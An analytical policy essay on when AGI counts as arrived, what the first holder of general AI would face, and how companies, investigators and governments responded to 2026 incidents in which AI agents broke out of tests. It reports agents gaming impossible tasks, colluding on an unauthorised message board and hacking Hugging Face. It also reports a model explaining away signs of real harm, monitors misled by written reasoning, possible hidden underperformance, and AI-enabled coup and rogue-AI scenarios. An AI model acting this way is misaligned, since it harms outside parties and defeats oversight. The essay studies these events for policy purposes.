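Live Science reports criticism that the 99.9% result relied on special software that rival developers can't use. That matters for ranking companies, but less for deciding whether Astra is AGI, since people also use their memories. Brockman made a similar point in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He thinks it matters little whether a system stores what it learns in its weights or in a file of notes, as long as it learns and adapts.

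ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, where Astra failed on more than a third of the test. It also doesn't accept a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world outside them often lacks. It calls Astra a step change but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

The case is even weaker under stricter definitions, such as the expert survey's. A looser definition creates a different problem for Brockman, because if Astra's level of general ability is enough for AGI, Astra was not the first to have it. Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, the same as Sol and lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 or Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

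### No first system

Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders had expected a point in time that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". Fortune (2026) reports him saying that AGI had instead come in bits and pieces.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that nothing abrupt happens when a system meets a definition of AGI. An atomic bomb has its effect at once, but a new AI model affects the economy only as businesses find uses for it, reorganise their work and win the trust of customers and regulators, which can take decades. A definition based on what a system can do can be checked at release, but the result reveals little about the consequences, while one based on economic effects can't be confirmed until long afterwards. That delay is a problem for both the $100 billion test and the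 Windfall Clause.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expected AI to grow as a widening range of services, each with a limited job such as translating a contract or testing a chip design. Together, these services could eventually do everything, including developing new services, without any single system that could do it all. Some of OpenAI's recent work fits this description. An unreleased model produced its Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. Other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. General ability may belong to these models as a group, in which case none of them would be the first general AI system.

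Neither argument rules out a sudden change in who holds power. Drexler's services could speed up AI research as much as a single system would, and a company with the best set of them might still get far ahead of its rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption is convincing for hospitals and banks, but much less so for AI companies, which can use a new model to help build its successor the day it is ready. If the danger comes from that loop, slow adoption in the rest of the economy offers little protection.

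### Measured triggers

A rule can take effect at the right time without mentioning AGI. Under its safety framework, OpenAI rates a model "critical" for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model to get that rating, and nobody had to settle whether it was AGI. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests when it saw that Astra might reach the threshold, then limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

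This worked better than any of the promises about AGI, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided how to respond to the result. An outside rule would need to specify much more, because scores depend heavily on how someone runs the test. In July the company tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Astra's score in the standard set-up ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. Live Science reports that OpenAI's draft announcement listed 98.6% where the published version had 99.9%. Those figures match ARC Prize's results for two different effort levels, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher one.

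If a rule took effect at a score of 90% on this test, Astra would have triggered it in one set-up and fallen far short in the other. Which score should count depends on what the rule does. If it imposes a duty, such as tighter security, regulators should use the highest score anyone can get, because a thief or a careless developer will also use the best set-up. If it benefits the developer, for example by releasing it from a contract, regulators should use the neutral set-up, because otherwise the developer will choose whichever set-up gives the result it wants.

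A trigger based on measured capabilities also fails if a model hides what it can do. OpenAI admits that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, which could make deliberate underperformance harder to notice. Someone also has to choose in advance which capabilities to measure, and a threshold for hacking would not catch a model that was unexpectedly good at persuading officials.

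### What this means for a two-period strategy

If there will be a recognisable first general AI system, it makes sense to attach duties to its arrival. There must then be a judge, accepted by everyone beforehand, to decide whether it has arrived. The judge needs access to unreleased models and a published definition of general AI. Microsoft and OpenAI's panel was a start, though only for their own dispute.

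If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no clear date separates a period for prevention from a period for remedies. A government that saves its remedies until AGI arrives may wait for years while damage accumulates, and promises that depend on AGI will take effect only when somebody finds it convenient to announce its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor favour building resilience continuously instead. On Drexler's view, the stop-and-assist promise has no obvious project to assist, since no single project is about to finish building AGI. Rules would have to cover whoever combines the AI services.

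With measured triggers, each capability has its own periods before and after it arrives. Astra's rating suggests that AI can already break into well-protected systems, so defenders need remedies now. If Amodei is right that models cannot yet build their successors without people, full recursive self-improvement has not arrived, and rules to prevent or delay it could still come in time.

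## What the holder of the first general AI would face

A developer that builds the first general AI system will have to decide what to do with it, whether or not anyone agrees that it counts as AGI. GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) charts these decisions for an imaginary company, C1, and colours good outcomes green, bad ones red and mixed ones orange.

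C1 might rush its AGI into use and lose control of it. It might keep the system to itself, or find that others have one too. Or AGI might arrive so gradually that society has time to adjust. GoodAI chose some extreme cases to provoke discussion and gave no probabilities. The chart is useful mainly because a different problem dominates in each case.

### Deploying, waiting or helping others

In the worst case, C1 finishes the first general AI while its rivals are still racing. It becomes anxious, deploys the system before making sure it is safe, and loses control. If the system then improves itself too fast for its developers to catch up, GoodAI offers no remedy. If it improves more slowly, the people whose lives it disrupts might push C1 and others into a safety consortium, which could bring the system back under control.

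Slow self-improvement would not be enough for that rescue to work. The consortium would also have to find members, money and authority over C1 during a crisis, while the system might be copying itself to other computers. GoodAI would prefer developers to start earlier, by working together on low-stakes safety problems and building up to an international body it calls "United AI". GoodAI admits that finding incentives to cooperate at each stage is still one of the biggest challenges.

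The best time to avoid the disaster is before C1 deploys anything. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called the decision about when to deploy the "deployment problem" and compared it to a race through a minefield. A developer that moves too fast may set off a mine that harms everyone, but one that moves too slowly may let a more reckless developer take the lead. Karnofsky analyzed the problem using an imaginary company, Magma, which had six months to two years before anyone else was likely to deploy a comparable system.

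Suppose, with invented numbers, that C1's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if C1 deploys it now, and a 10% chance after six more months of safety work. A careless rival, whose system carries a 40% risk, might deploy during those months, and whoever deploys first forestalls the other. If the rival's chance of being first is p, waiting carries a risk of

0.4p + 0.1(1 − p).

This is below 20% as long as p is less than one in three. If the rival's system were only as risky as C1's is now, waiting would never be more dangerous than deploying. The case for hurrying also weakens if C1's deployment wouldn't stop the rival, because the world would then face the rival's risk either way. A company that overestimates how careful it is, or how well it can stop rivals, will therefore deploy too early.

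C1 has options besides deploying its system or waiting. Karnofsky suggested that a leading developer warn others about dangers it has found, share safety methods, and keep its most dangerous knowledge from careless rivals. C1 could also use its own system defensively, for example to find and repair software flaws before another developer's AI exploits them. But defensive use is still deployment, so C1 would first need good evidence that it could control the system.

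### A monopoly

If C1 does control its AGI and keeps it secret through security and a loyal staff, GoodAI imagines that C1 might conquer the world, share the benefits with everyone, or keep them and leave society very unequal. C1 might also lose interest in this world and secretly leave to explore the universe. The outcome depends almost entirely on C1's intentions, but C1 is made up of many people and is subject to a government.

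*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a person who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse to help. AI could do their work, and the report describes three ways this could put a small group in charge. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into a system that armies and ministries later adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI with abilities, such as planning or hacking, that nobody else can match.

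They recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the same abilities. These measures are much easier to introduce while C1 still depends on people who can object. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that AI researchers jointly refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The researchers would lose most of their influence once AI could do their research.

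Forethought, a research group in Oxford, also expects this danger to arise before the danger of AI taking over by itself, because a less capable AI system could seize power if powerful people helped it.

The holder of the first general AI might end up governing everyone, even if nobody planned it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the board of the first AGI project would by default decide what its systems obey. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could gain such a large advantage that nobody could overrule the board. The project would then be a world government in practice. The note is a work in progress, and its recommendations are tentative.

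A private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its government starts with far more force and can take over the company. If it did get that far, the chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. The note therefore favours a project led by several democratic governments, under a temporary arrangement that they must renegotiate after some years. Each country would have a fixed, weighted share of the vote, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital people.

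The time limit may be the most valuable part of this plan, because it lets people postpone designing a permanent government until they know more and have AI to help them. Limiting the coalition to democracies is a weaker safeguard. The note cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. Even in the countries most likely to join the project, 31% agreed.

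The assumption that C1's government would step in also has two problems. The government may not find out in time, because a company may use a system internally for months before announcing it. And if officials seize the system in a hurry, they transfer the monopoly to whoever runs the government, who may be just as tempted to misuse it.

### Several holders

GoodAI gives three ways C1's monopoly on the system could end: rivals finish their own at about the same time, someone leaks the system, or C1 gives it away.

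Theft could end C1's lead fastest, and it would also undermine a decision to delay deployment. If C1 plans six months of testing and a thief copies the system in the first month, the thief could deploy the copy before the testing ends. C1 therefore needs strong security before the system exists. Forethought points out that countries which fear domination may steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project. A credible promise to share the benefits and respect other countries' sovereignty would reduce the motive for all three.

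Once several parties have AGI, the main problem is how they treat one another. GoodAI imagines either a "war of AGIs" or a stable balance like the one after the Second World War. In either case, people without access might end up in a separate, poorer economy. The holders could still agree on rules and warn each other about accidents, but no single company could withdraw the technology.

Ordinary people might suffer even if the holders never fought. At a July 2025 workshop on life after AGI, Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model in which states can settle into a balance that preserves citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises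 both talks. If Patell is right, the number of holders AGI spreads to matters for citizens' welfare.

### A gradual transition

In GoodAI's gentlest scenario, narrow AI takes over one kind of work after another until general AI arrives. Developers learn to trust each other by cooperating on the safety of narrow systems. Governments raise more money to support people who lose their jobs, and may eventually pay everyone a basic income.

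GoodAI noticed that under this plan, a company that works only on AGI and never sells narrow AI might stay outside the safety arrangements altogether. C1 could be such a company. GoodAI also doubted that governments without their own AGI could raise enough through ordinary taxes. Developers' promises to share extraordinary profits would help only if they could still be enforced when the profits came.

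In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects the years between AGI and superintelligence to be dangerous because governments will have to make their most important decisions about AI while AGI is disrupting politics. Office workers in many countries might lose their jobs at the same time and demand drastic laws. Countries that depend on selling digital services could lose whole industries. Leicht thinks most attempts to write superintelligence policy now will fail to address what matters. He would instead study the effects on jobs, widen access to advanced AI and get more expertise into government.

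His argument assumes no rapid intelligence explosion. If superintelligence came a few months after AGI, governments would not have time to use the expertise he wants them to build. But his measures would still be useful if AGI were late, so they avoid the problem of false alarms.

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues described a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People have influence partly because companies need them as workers and customers, and states need them as taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do what people do, these institutions have less reason to serve people, and any company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't, because people decide more slowly. Elections and shareholder meetings could continue but have less and less effect on decisions. Some oil states already show part of this pattern, since a government funded by oil depends less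 on its taxpayers' consent.

A basic income would replace lost wages, but people who live on it would depend on whoever sets the amount. GoodAI also mentions a dividend from a public fund that owns shares and bonds, which would give people a claim as owners. That is probably better, though a government that no longer needed its citizens could still take the fund away.

There is no obvious moment to begin a remedy in this case, because nobody launches a coup or loses control of a machine on a particular day. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and organised the July 2025 workshop, said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after AGI. This is one researcher's judgement, but it is a reason to distrust the green parts of GoodAI's chart, which show where C1 might end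 up but not what would keep it there.

### What can wait until AI can help

A sceptic might say that alignment is the only one of these problems people need to solve now. A misaligned superintelligence would take over, making the other problems irrelevant, and an aligned one could solve them better than people can today. Forethought agrees that the prospect of AI help is often a good reason to wait. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, spending more now on searching for drugs by hand has limited value.

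MacAskill and Moorhouse's test for the exceptions is that a problem needs work beforehand if at least one of these is true:

- It arises before AI is able to help with it.
- The opportunity to solve it closes early. Today's decisions may set lasting precedents, institutions may take years to build, or people may accept fair terms only while nobody knows who will win.
- Early work would change who gets help from superintelligence, when they get it, or what kind of advice it gives.

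A seizure of power by a few people meets all three conditions. They might succeed with AI of only moderate ability, and any superintelligence built later would then belong to them, so nobody else could use it to restore the old balance of power. Almost everyone in the United States would probably agree today that no small group should control the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that control, those people will have more reason to resist limits on it. The rules also have to say how sure an AI system must be that a president's order is unconstitutional before it refuses, and a government should settle this before its army depends on the system.

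Sharing the gains from AGI can partly wait. Nobody knows what the economy will look like, so AI could later help to work out taxes and payments. But the right to a share has to be settled early, while each side still fears losing. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning a race and China a 20% chance, and each values a share of the future at the square root of its size, so that a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. These numbers are invented, but they show why both might sign:

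| | Value of the race | Value of a guaranteed 80–20 split |
|---|---|---|
| Country with an 80% chance | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Country with a 20% chance | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Once the United States had won, it could keep everything or honour the agreement and give up a fifth. It would value the first outcome at 1 and the second at 0.89. The temptation to cheat would be fairly small, because the last fifth adds little to a country that already has the rest, but a winner with a decisive strategic advantage would face no penalty for cheating. Forethought accepts that making such promises credible is very hard and hopes that AI can help. However, the parties would have to make the agreement before they had the means to enforce it.

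Asking AI to solve the slow loss of human influence could make it worse, though its slowness makes it seem the easiest of the three problems to postpone. A government that lets AI advisers make its hard decisions, including how to keep people in charge, gives up some control. Theoretical work on the problem can wait, but people need to settle early who has access to good advisers, whether those advisers flatter their users, and which decisions officials must still understand for themselves. The test is least helpful for this problem because nobody can say when it will be too late to act.

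### Rehearsing the crisis

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, expect governments to make much of their AGI policy in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for governments to settle policy in advance. So they have built two-hour "Day After" exercises in which players typically act as the president's senior national security advisers. The players receive a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, discuss what to recommend, then learn how the crisis has developed and discuss it again. Girven reports that RAND ran 52 sessions with nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

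*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a scenario that comes close to C1's situation. The players first hear that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for support.

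The players had to judge whether the company's claim was true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted to act aggressively and bypass the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. All this makes C1's government less likely to step in promptly, because officials would first have to find out what C1 had.

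*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions, beginning in spring 2025, in which players worked through another scenario. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on American robots, vehicles, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own are responsible and have spread around the world.

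At first nobody knew who had attacked, and the possible responses were incompatible. If China was responsible, players wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They wished the government had already prepared:

- a way to trace an AI-enabled attack quickly, and experts who could analyse the AI system behind it
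- the ability to shut down particular robots and infrastructure without shutting down everything, which would require the cooperation of the companies that make them
- backup systems for essentials such as finance, food and health care, and communications that a rogue AI had not compromised
- a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, set up before the crisis

Players also identified measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They disagreed about the public's role. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

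In a third scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 119 people took part in ten sessions and gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

Most of these wishes meet Forethought's test because they take years to fulfil. A government can't build a second control system for its power grid while the first is under attack. Some wishes could be fulfilled sooner, and the American and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up an incident channel much like the one players wanted.

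The exercises are more useful for finding gaps than for showing how a real government would behave. Only 17 of the 50 players in the Robot Insurgency sessions were current or former officials. One session had a single official among 12 players, while another had only officials. RAND's analysts inferred some of the wishes from the discussion. Because the players advised a president, the sessions reveal little about what the company's board would do.

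### How long one holder would be alone

C1's choices depend heavily on how soon someone else will have AGI. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said in November that another leading American company would usually follow within a few months, and a Chinese company within six to twelve months.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research group Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, judging by release dates. The article adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer. It estimates that Chinese developers would be about 13 or 14 months behind if they didn't learn from American advances, based partly on an estimate that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power.

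On this evidence, another American company would probably catch up with an American C1 in about three months, and a Chinese company in seven to nine months. Theft could shorten either period to almost nothing. New limits on chips and on copying American models might lengthen the Chinese company's delay, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of nine months.

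C1 could also affect how long its lead lasted. If it sold access to its system, rivals could train their own systems on its answers. If it kept the system internal, rivals would have less to copy and the monopoly would last longer, but outsiders would also know less about what C1 was doing, which would make it harder to supervise.

The size of a three-month lead depends on how fast the leader is moving, so comparing it with the American monopoly on the atomic bomb could mislead if AI greatly speeds up research. That monopoly lasted four years, and the United States still could not dominate the Soviet Union. But suppose C1's AGI makes its research ten times as fast. A rival three months behind still reaches AGI three months later, but by then C1 has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old speed, roughly the distance between the best models of March 2024 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September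 2026. The tenfold figure is invented, and shortages of computing power could keep the real one much lower.

If research doesn't speed up that much, a short lead is unlikely to turn C1 into a world government by accident, and C1 should expect to be one of several holders of general AI. Agreements to share power become more credible, because a country that comes second will soon be able to punish a winner that cheats. Competition also becomes more intense, because each holder has a reason to deploy quickly and replace workers before its rivals do. This makes job losses and the slow loss of human influence more urgent problems.

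A short lead gives less protection against a coup, because plotters need an advantage over their own country's institutions for only a few days or weeks. A foreign rival that reaches AGI months later can't easily undo the result. A second American company with a similar system could help defenders, unless the plotters controlled it too.

Waiting becomes much harder because C1 would have less than six months, the shortest time Karnofsky gave Magma. Anthropic's four-month wait with Mythos, the nearest real example, probably used up much of its lead. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, C1 could make its system safe enough only if its rivals waited too.

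A longer lead would help only if its holder was willing to use it to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would need to be to slow down. None of them had a clear answer. A company in C1's position might likewise keep racing with a year's lead because it had never decided how much of its lead it was willing to give up.

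## Remedies after the AI break-ins of 2026

The players in RAND's exercises imagined AI agents attacking computers on their own. In July 2026 this happened on a much smaller scale, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Over the next five months, companies, outside investigators and governments tried various remedies. The US government had tried another in June by forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were using.

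### What the agents did

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and gave them practice targets, intending each to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found one another on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

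The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success. But they believed that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained the codes, although OpenAI had never set up such a check. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about that grader.

Hugging Face concluded from its own investigation that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR's explanation of their behavior is probably more accurate, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning.

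A model's task in a hacking test is to break into something, so a break-in during one isn't automatically a sign of misalignment. In this case, though, the agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and that attacking it was unethical. They joined in because they thought the cheating research would help everyone on the board, and because they tended to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly took part.

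Other companies had similar cases. Anthropic found four break-ins by Claude models, the earliest in January. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own case. Testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake left it connected to the internet. Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the systems it attacked were part of the simulation.

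On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from several points in the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. In the real incident, the model had published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

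Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An unreleased research model stopped after identifying its surroundings as real, but continued in most reruns.

The new diagnosis calls for a different remedy. A tester can fix a faulty connection in an afternoon, but a model that explains away signs of harm may do so again wherever another barrier fails. Anthropic took 41 days to correct itself, even with full access to its own model and records.

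### The responses in order

The table counts days from 11 July, when hundreds of agents turned to attacking Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Days elapsed | Response | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | 2 | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access | Limited the damage |
| 21 July | 10 | OpenAI disclosed the attack | Helped others look for similar cases |
| 29 July | 18 | METR began its investigation at OpenAI | Gathered evidence for preventing a repeat |
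| 10 August | 30 | Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra | Gained time to prevent a repeat |
| 26 August | 46 | METR and OpenAI published reports, and OpenAI described tighter containment | Aimed to prevent a repeat |
| 31 August | 51 | Anthropic described tighter containment and monitoring | Aimed to prevent a repeat |
| 9 September | 60 | Anthropic judged its own incidents misaligned | Accepted blame and aimed to prevent a repeat |
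| 28 September | 79 | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Kept a model with similar faults from the public |
| 16 November | 128 | California sued OpenAI | Assigned blame, and sought repayment and preventive orders |
| 4 December | 146 | Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations | Could assign blame and lead to fines |

Very little of the response repaired damage, because nobody can reliably take back copied data. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI notified the organisations its models had affected, which let them make their own repairs.

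### What the investigators could examine

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

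The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether its planned fixes would work. The investigation therefore established much about what had happened and why the agents joined in, but little about how to prevent a repeat. METR had argued for independent investigations of root causes, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

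OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong still objected to the terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have, required by law if necessary.

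METR stands by its findings but concedes that it took into account how its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Compulsory investigations would remove that pressure. Anthropic has since offered METR much better terms: at least eight weeks, records from outside the period of the incidents, and staff free to share confidential information. However, the developer still decides how much access to give.

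### Containment and cancelled releases

OpenAI responded with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out similar changes, including requirements for outside testing partners.

Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught them reliably. A monitor that reviews actions afterwards flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half. A misaligned model can therefore mislead its monitor unintentionally by rationalizing its actions in its written reasoning.

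Newer models also behaved better. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake, so their rate in a real environment could be lower. Anthropic found no single cause of the original behaviour, though its evidence suggests additional alignment training helped.

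When OpenAI paused Astra, it may have become the first frontier company to publicly slow a model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI released Astra 24 days after that report. By then, according to its *Safety overview*, the company had isolated its development work more strictly and encrypted saved copies of the model.

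OpenAI took a stronger step when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model didn't quite meet its standard for "staying within scope and authorization" or for how it told users about its work (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026)). The July agents had ignored the limits of their task in a similar way. This time OpenAI's tests caught a related fault before release, but the company had not eliminated the fault in the eleven weeks since the attack.

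OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but kept the underlying model, which it plans to use for later GPT-6 models, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*. Cancelling a release protects customers, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because the July attack came from agents inside OpenAI's own tests.

### California's lawsuit

State officials began by seeking information. On 3 August, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, a demand announced in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later, and California served one on 30 September.

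California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). OpenAI's disclosures lend some support to this. The company has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

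OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Other companies had similar incidents, but that doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI missed its own warnings. No court has ruled on that charge.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. These were not 80 attacks on other companies, but an official with legal powers still obtained a fuller count than OpenAI had voluntarily given the public. However, companies may record and report less if their own figures can later be used against them.

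The penalties might be small. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 violations against each, the total would be $400,000, roughly METR's estimate of the cost in computing credits of its six days of AI-assisted analysis. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct. The orders to stop unsafe testing would do more to prevent a repeat, if a court grants them before the technology has changed.

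### The European Commission and the research exemption

In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and it received their answers on 24 November. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission planned to open formal investigations in December, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

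The EU's AI Act may not cover the break-ins, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts some research and development done before a product goes on sale. But Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the riskiest general models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, and to report serious incidents (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*). Bloomberg's sources suggest that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

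An exemption for research is reasonable as long as the research stays inside the laboratory. If the exemption also covers tests that break into other companies, the Commission would have little power over the stage at which these incidents occurred. Otherwise, a company could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would give it a far stronger reason to contain tests than California's $2,500 penalty.

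### Recalling a released model

The fastest government action of the year came a month before the Hugging Face attack. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*).

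The department cited reports that people could override Fable's safeguards and use it to create cybersecurity threats. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Access began to return the next day, 19 days after the order. The recall was both a remedy for a release the government thought unsafe and a precaution against criminals using the model in attacks.

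So a government can recall a frontier model within hours if the model runs only on its developer's computers and the developer obeys. The threat of keeping the model offline also gave officials leverage. California has had no comparable leverage over OpenAI, which has kept selling its models while the case continues.

The power to recall a model does not extend to models whose weights people have already downloaded. Sam Altman gave this as a reason for delaying an open model in 2025, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*). Since open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, a recall may keep similar abilities out of general use for less than a year.

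The legal basis was also weak. Lawfare notes that this was the first time the government had used export controls to limit access to an AI model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that those controls normally cover goods or technology that move abroad, whereas the weights of a hosted model stay in the United States and foreign customers only send it questions. Harvard Law Review calls the export rules "a strained fit" and finds that no other single authority squarely supports the order. A developer that sued might win, or at least delay a recall that must happen quickly to work.

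When the government uses this power without a clear procedure, its reasons are also hard to judge. In February, the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June order amounted to the compulsory approval that the president's own executive order had ruled out. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a law could keep the 90-minute deadline and require officials to justify each order soon after issuing it.

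A recall of this kind would not have stopped the July attack, because the agents were running inside OpenAI. A recall also requires the developer to control its own computers, and agents had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's.

### Whether the remedies came in time

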